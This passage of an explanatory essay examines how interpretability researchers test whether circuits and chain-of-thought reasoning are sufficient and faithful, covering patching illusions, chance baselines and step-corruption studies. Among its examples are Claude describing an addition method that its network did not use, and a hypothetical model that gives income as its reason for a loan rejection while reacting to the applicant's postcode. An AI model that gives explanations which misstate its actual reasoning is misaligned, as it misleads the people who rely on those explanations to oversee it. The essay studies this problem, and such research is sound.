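They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the edges form a chain, so cutting any one of them breaks the route from the input to the output. The 99.9% therefore shows that the network can do the task without this route, as we would expect if the head normally works against the answer.

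The drop after a second cut is much harder to explain. Once the head's edge to the output is cut, the head's values can affect the answer only through the last two MLP blocks and the heads in the last layer. Yet also cutting the edge from the first MLP block to those values lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the altered network favours the repeated name. Suppression by head 10.7 doesn't account for this. Until someone explains the drop, it is weak evidence that the network relies on the chain.

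When Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the 20 sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing. So the sheaves don't seem to be separate routes, because they depend on the same chain even though they have few edges in common. With the three edges banned, the researchers found no sheaf above 80% on the whole task. They did find good ones when they split the prompts by which name comes first, but that makes the task easier, since a circuit can then copy the first name, or the second, without detecting which one is repeated.

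### Dormant pathways

Researchers have debated a similar problem with subspace patching, a more precise intervention. Activation patching usually replaces a component's whole activation, a list of numbers. Subspace patching changes the activation only along one direction, a weighted combination of those numbers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a patch can create a route the network doesn't normally use.

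Their toy network has an input x and three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. h₁ is disconnected because it has no effect on the output. h₂ is dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in activations from an input of 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally:

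1. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The part of this difference that lies along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The second patch works as well as the first, even though it does not change h₃. The disconnected unit's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit.

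Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the signal that indicates which of the two names comes first. One search covered the hidden activations of the MLP block in layer 8, which the earlier circuit study had found unimportant. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on the block's output. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100% removes the preference for the right name, and a larger reduction means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

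| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

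Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP block but preserves most of the effect in the residual stream. The researchers take this as evidence that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is real.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that h₃ in the toy network fails the same check. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected too, since raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 doesn't change the output. After they remove that part, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

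That figure depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the remaining direction to unit length. With rescaling, the output is 5, but the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, that direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. Either way, the check fails to separate the two directions in the toy network, which supports the broader objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are artificial in this example, because the two directions swap roles if the hidden layer is described with rotated axes. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

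Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, and point out that a large percentage reduction can mean very little. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer doesn't change. The original paper defends the measure on the grounds that several components often share a task, so three shifts of about 50% would together change the answer.

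Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment and got similar results, with 4% of answers changing for the MLP block and 70% for the residual stream. They reject the word "illusion" and describe such effects as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. This disagreement matters less here because both groups find that the MLP block contributes little to the signal. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output, but the network may never use it that way.

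### How a search finds a convenient route

DiscoGP, the method that produced the three-edge sheaf, uses three penalties in its search. None of them compares the circuit's activations with those in the normal run, so the search does not favor a route because the network uses it.

The sufficiency criterion may even select a circuit that the network doesn't use. In the opposed network, when X is 3, {A} outputs 6 because no other node reduces its output, while {B} outputs 3. Of the seven possible circuits with at least one node, only {B} and the full network always give the right output. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore return {B}, even though B normally works against the output.

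A larger search has more opportunities to find such a route. There are 2,047 ways to choose one or more of the 11 edges that the 20 sheaves share, and a direction in the MLP block has 3,072 adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of a second experiment in the original paper, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The search in that experiment learned a separate direction for each pair of facts. A direction learned from a single pair may do no more than return the other prompt's answer, so they say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

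Analysts also search when they try different prompts, ablations, thresholds and random seeds. If each analysis has a 1% chance of producing a convincing circuit that the network doesn't use, the chance that at least one of 100 independent analyses will produce one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reader who sees only the successful analysis can't correct for the others.

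### Comparisons with chance

One safeguard is to compare the candidate circuit with random ones. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits, each by adding random paths from the input to the output until it had a chosen number of edges. They then counted how many were less faithful than the candidate. Their null hypothesis was that the candidate beats less than 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the usual 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

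The easiest version of the test compares the candidate with random circuits of the same size, and larger random circuits make it harder. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the model's size, and the other two beat random circuits with 90%. The scores are therefore unlikely to be due to luck. However, the comparison unfairly favors a circuit found by an automated search, because the search picks the best of many candidates, while each random circuit is a single draw.

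*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a fairer comparison, which is to run the same search on networks with the same architecture but random weights. The researcher creates N such networks, records the best score the search finds in each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (N + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.040. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With only 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

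The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, were better than guessing at predicting whether film reviews were positive. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised copies of BERT. Comparing them only with guessing would have given a misleading impression of what BERT had learned.

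A low p-value for a circuit would show that the search doesn't find equally good circuits in untrained networks, but not that the trained network uses the circuit. The three-edge sheaf would probably pass the test, because a head with random weights is unlikely to lower the logits of names so reliably. Training may have given the head that ability for a different purpose.

### Comparisons with the normal run

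A more direct check is to record the circuit's activations twice, once in isolation and once in the full network on the same prompt. In all three small networks, B is 3 in isolation. In the normal run, it is 3 only in the redundant network and 0 or −3 in the other two. For the three-edge sheaf, a researcher could compare how much head 10.7 attends to each name in the two runs. If it attends evenly in isolation but mainly to "Mary" in the full network, the sheaf doesn't describe what the head normally does.

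In a large network, the two sets of activations will rarely match exactly, and there is no obvious cutoff for how similar they should be. Wu and colleagues also warn against drawing causal conclusions from activations alone, because an activation can correlate strongly with a concept and still have little effect on the output. The comparison is therefore more convincing when combined with an intervention on the full network.

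Interchange interventions are well suited to this. Suppose the input is 3 and we set B to the value it takes in the full network when the input is 5. Someone who accepts {B} as the explanation would predict an output of 5.

| Network | Value given to B | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Redundant | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Opposed | −5 | 5 | 1 |

In the backup network the output doesn't change, and in the opposed network it changes in the wrong direction. In the redundant network the prediction is right, but it fails if we swap the two inputs. With an input of 5 and B set to 3, the output stays at 5 because A is still 5. Together, the two interventions on the redundant network show that B is active and that it isn't the only route.

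This works because we chose B before the test. A method such as distributed alignment search instead chooses what to intervene on by optimising for success on the same kind of intervention. *The Dead Salmons* warns that a sufficiently flexible search can reach high interchange accuracy even if the network doesn't implement the proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers usually estimate this accuracy from a random sample of inputs, since testing every combination is rarely practical.

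Wang and colleagues have already made a similar intervention on head 10.7. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and left the other heads unchanged. The network's preference for the right name increased substantially. If this is the head in the three-edge sheaf, the sheaf gets the right answer from a component that makes the full network less likely to give it.

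## Testing a model's written reasoning for sufficiency

A written argument can also reach the right answer through steps the network didn't use. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People read it as an explanation, and researchers test it much as they test circuits, by checking whether the steps are enough to produce the answer.

A chain of reasoning can be sufficient in two senses. It has textual sufficiency if a reader, or the model itself, can get from the written steps to the answer. It has internal sufficiency if the network contains the computation that the steps describe, and that computation can produce the answer by itself. Papers don't always distinguish the two. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) defines faithfulness as whether the chain "logically supports the final answer",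 which is textual sufficiency.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, describes the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 is 15, so write 5 and carry 1, and then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Anyone who follows these steps gets 95, so the explanation has textual sufficiency.

The researchers traced the computation and found a different method. One path in the network estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit exactly. In a hypothetical example where the first path puts the sum in the nineties and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, and the network doesn't have to carry a 1.

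Claude wrote this explanation after giving the answer, so it couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model rereads it while producing each new token. If the model writes "carry the 1" and uses those words when it works out the tens digit, the text is part of what causes the answer. But the text doesn't show how the network gets from each line to the next.

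### What each test measures

Researchers mainly use three tests:

| Test | What the experimenter does | What it means if the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | Gives the steps without the question | The steps are sufficient |
| Truncation | Keeps the opening steps and forces an answer | The opening steps are sufficient, given the question, and the rest are not necessary |
| Error insertion | Puts a mistake in a step | The correct version of that step is not necessary |

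The steps-only test is the closest to running a circuit alone, but a model can pass it by copying the answer if the last step states it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, which mostly copied the wrong answer. Larger models followed it less often, with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 doing so 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about 1%.

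A fair test must therefore remove the answer line. If the experimenter leaves the question in the prompt, as Garcia did, the test also needs a comparison run with the question alone, because the model may ignore the steps and solve the problem again.

### How early the answer settles

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought off after each sentence and asked the model to answer. The answer often stayed the same, especially in larger models, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026).

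Models trained to reason at length show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced Qwen3-4B to answer before it began reasoning and again after each sentence. The answer changed at some point on only 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed. The 32% figure is low partly because the answer almost never changed on one easy task, choosing a software tool. On multiple-choice questions, it changed about half the time.

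*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. This count can include more tokens than one that starts when the answer settles, because the model may switch to another answer and back. If the forced answers are C, B, C and C, the model first reaches its final answer at the first step but settles on it only at the third. *Concise-9B* (2026) measures when the answer settles, checking every 2,048 tokens. The answer settled before the end in 88% of chains on one set of problems and 83% on another. Half of all chains had settled within the first 36% of the reasoning, and wrong answers often settled early too.

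The results depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, with the answers, if any, that a second model identified from reading the same partial chains. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the second model could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the second model's answers both began near chance and improved together.

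The measure of mismatch was the difference in how quickly the two accuracies rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.334 and 0.185, so some mismatch remained even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond. The reader could reply that the text was not enough to tell, an option meant to discourage it from working out the answer itself. Its late answers therefore show when the text indicated an answer, and a reader trying to solve the question might have found one earlier.

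If the answer is the same after truncation, the missing text wasn't necessary. It may still have affected the answer in the full run, since the question and the written steps may each be enough to produce it (overdetermination). An early answer also doesn't prove that the later text is false, because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, reasoning written after the conclusion was inevitable can still be faithful. For example, the model might have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down.

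A sufficiency test should check whether the reasoning leads to the model's original answer, even if that answer was wrong. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each chain and found that models retained most of their accuracy and that some wrong answers became right. This is useful for saving tokens, but a shortened chain that leads to the right answer doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong one.

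### Inserting mistakes

Early work treated a model's reasoning as more faithful if adding mistakes to it often changed the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) ranked prompting methods partly by this measure. Reasoning can score well on it by being necessary for the answer, even if it is not sufficient.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BBH). The table shows how often the model went on to give a wrong answer:

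| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The BBH figures are probably too high, because human annotators rejected 40% of a small sample of the cases labelled as errors. But difficulty also matters within arithmetic. Changing numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder multistep arithmetic. The written steps seem to affect the answer most on problems the model can't easily solve without them.

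A right answer after a mistake is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the altered step, or it may have corrected the mistake. A language model sorted these cases, and the share it classified as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on its instructions. The distinction matters because a model that corrects a mistake must have read the step. As with backup heads, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original step did nothing.

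The answer line can distort this test as well. When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K chains, the accuracy of a small Qwen model fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed first, it fell by only 4 points. The model was mostly copying the answer from that line, so someone who ran only the standard test would have wrongly concluded that the last steps of the reasoning were crucial.

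### Scoring and pruning single steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step for both properties. They alter a step by slightly changing its numbers, force an answer right after it, and record P, the model's confidence in the answer it gives after the full chain:

necessity effect = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)

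sufficiency effect = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|) / 2

Suppose a chain of thought works out 12 × 15 = 180 and then checks the result by adding 120 and 60. If altering the check lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.97, the check's necessity effect is 0.01. If the earlier steps are wrong and an intact check raises confidence from 0.30 to 0.80, its sufficiency effect is 0.50. Averaging the two effects gives a score of 0.255. Testing necessity alone would make the check look unimportant, as it does with B in the OR network.

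Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved accuracy in Nemotron3-Super-120B, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training a smaller Nemotron model on pruned chains shortened its reasoning by about one-third, from 732 to 488 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. The paper incorrectly calls this a 66% reduction.

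Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a different team from the one that developed sheaves, adapt three probabilities from Judea Pearl's theory of causation:

- PS (sufficiency) = P(the answer would be right with this chain, given that it was wrong without it)
- PN (necessity) = P(the answer would be wrong with this step replaced, given that it was right with the original chain)
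- PNS (both) = P(the answer is right with the original chain and wrong with the step replaced)

If the original chain always leads to the right answer, PNS is 1 minus the probability of a right answer after the replacement. To estimate it, the program replaces a step, generates several continuations and has another model judge whether each is sound. If 8 out of 10 are sound, PNS is 0.2. The program drops the step if PNS is below a chosen threshold.

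On one set of mathematics problems, pruning shortened QwQ-32B-Preview's chains from an average of 50.3 steps to 11.0, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the pruning procedure uses the known right answer. Training new models on the chains is a better test. Three small models trained on pruned chains all wrote less on these problems than copies trained on the unpruned chains. Two were also more accurate, but the third scored 78.2%, compared with 81.6% for its unpruned-chain copy.

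Pruning seems a good way to produce concise solutions, but the procedure prunes only chains that reach the right answer, so it can't help explain mistakes. A pruned chain also omits steps that may have influenced the model's original answer.

### Several pathways behind one sentence

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied the internals of Llama-2 7B while it wrote its reasoning. The problems used made-up words, so the model couldn't rely on remembered facts. For example, given that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, the model is asked whether Max is bright. It writes that Max is a lempus, that lempuses are tumpuses, that Max is therefore a tumpus, and so on.

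At each step, several attention heads wrote the next answer word to the output at the same time. All were in the 16th layer, about halfway through the model, or later. Dutta and colleagues traced where these heads got the word and found three sources: the question, the reasoning written so far, and the worked examples at the start of the prompt. Heads that took the word from the written reasoning appeared mainly when the model drew an inference or was about to. When the model was copying a statement, the word came from the question. Heads that took the word from the worked examples were not using the argument, since the word had a different role in those examples.

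The sentence "Max is a tumpus" looks like a conclusion from the two statements before it. That may fairly describe the heads that read those statements, but it omits any other heads that supplied the same word from elsewhere. A text can therefore describe one route accurately and still be incomplete, like a report that names only {A} in the OR network.

The study doesn't show that each pathway could produce the word on its own. The researchers traced the pathways after replacing the activations of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages, which preserved about 90% of its accuracy. The pathways therefore belong to a sufficient circuit, and the intact model may use others. The researchers also did not study the MLP blocks.

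In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model works out "Texas" and then "Austin", while also using a direct shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, and it came from intervening on the network rather than on any text. But the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic says that even a prompt of a few dozen words can take hours to understand.

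### What a pass allows someone to say

Suppose a model usually fails to reach its original answer from the question alone, but reaches it when also given its written steps with the answer line removed. Then the question and steps together are enough for this model to reach the answer, and the steps contribute something the question alone does not. Sometimes that is all we require of the steps, since a mathematical proof, for example, is valid however the model found it.

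Because the test didn't examine the model's internal computation, it doesn't show that the model gave its answer for the reasons it wrote down. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim as a separate type of failure that better statistics on the same measurement won't fix.

The difference matters most to people who read a chain of thought to find out why a model did something. A model might reject a loan application and write that the applicant's income is too low. That reason might be enough to justify the rejection, and another model that read it might reach the same decision, even if the first model was responding to the applicant's postcode. To test whether the postcode affected the decision, an investigator would have to change it, keep the income the same, and see whether the decision changes.
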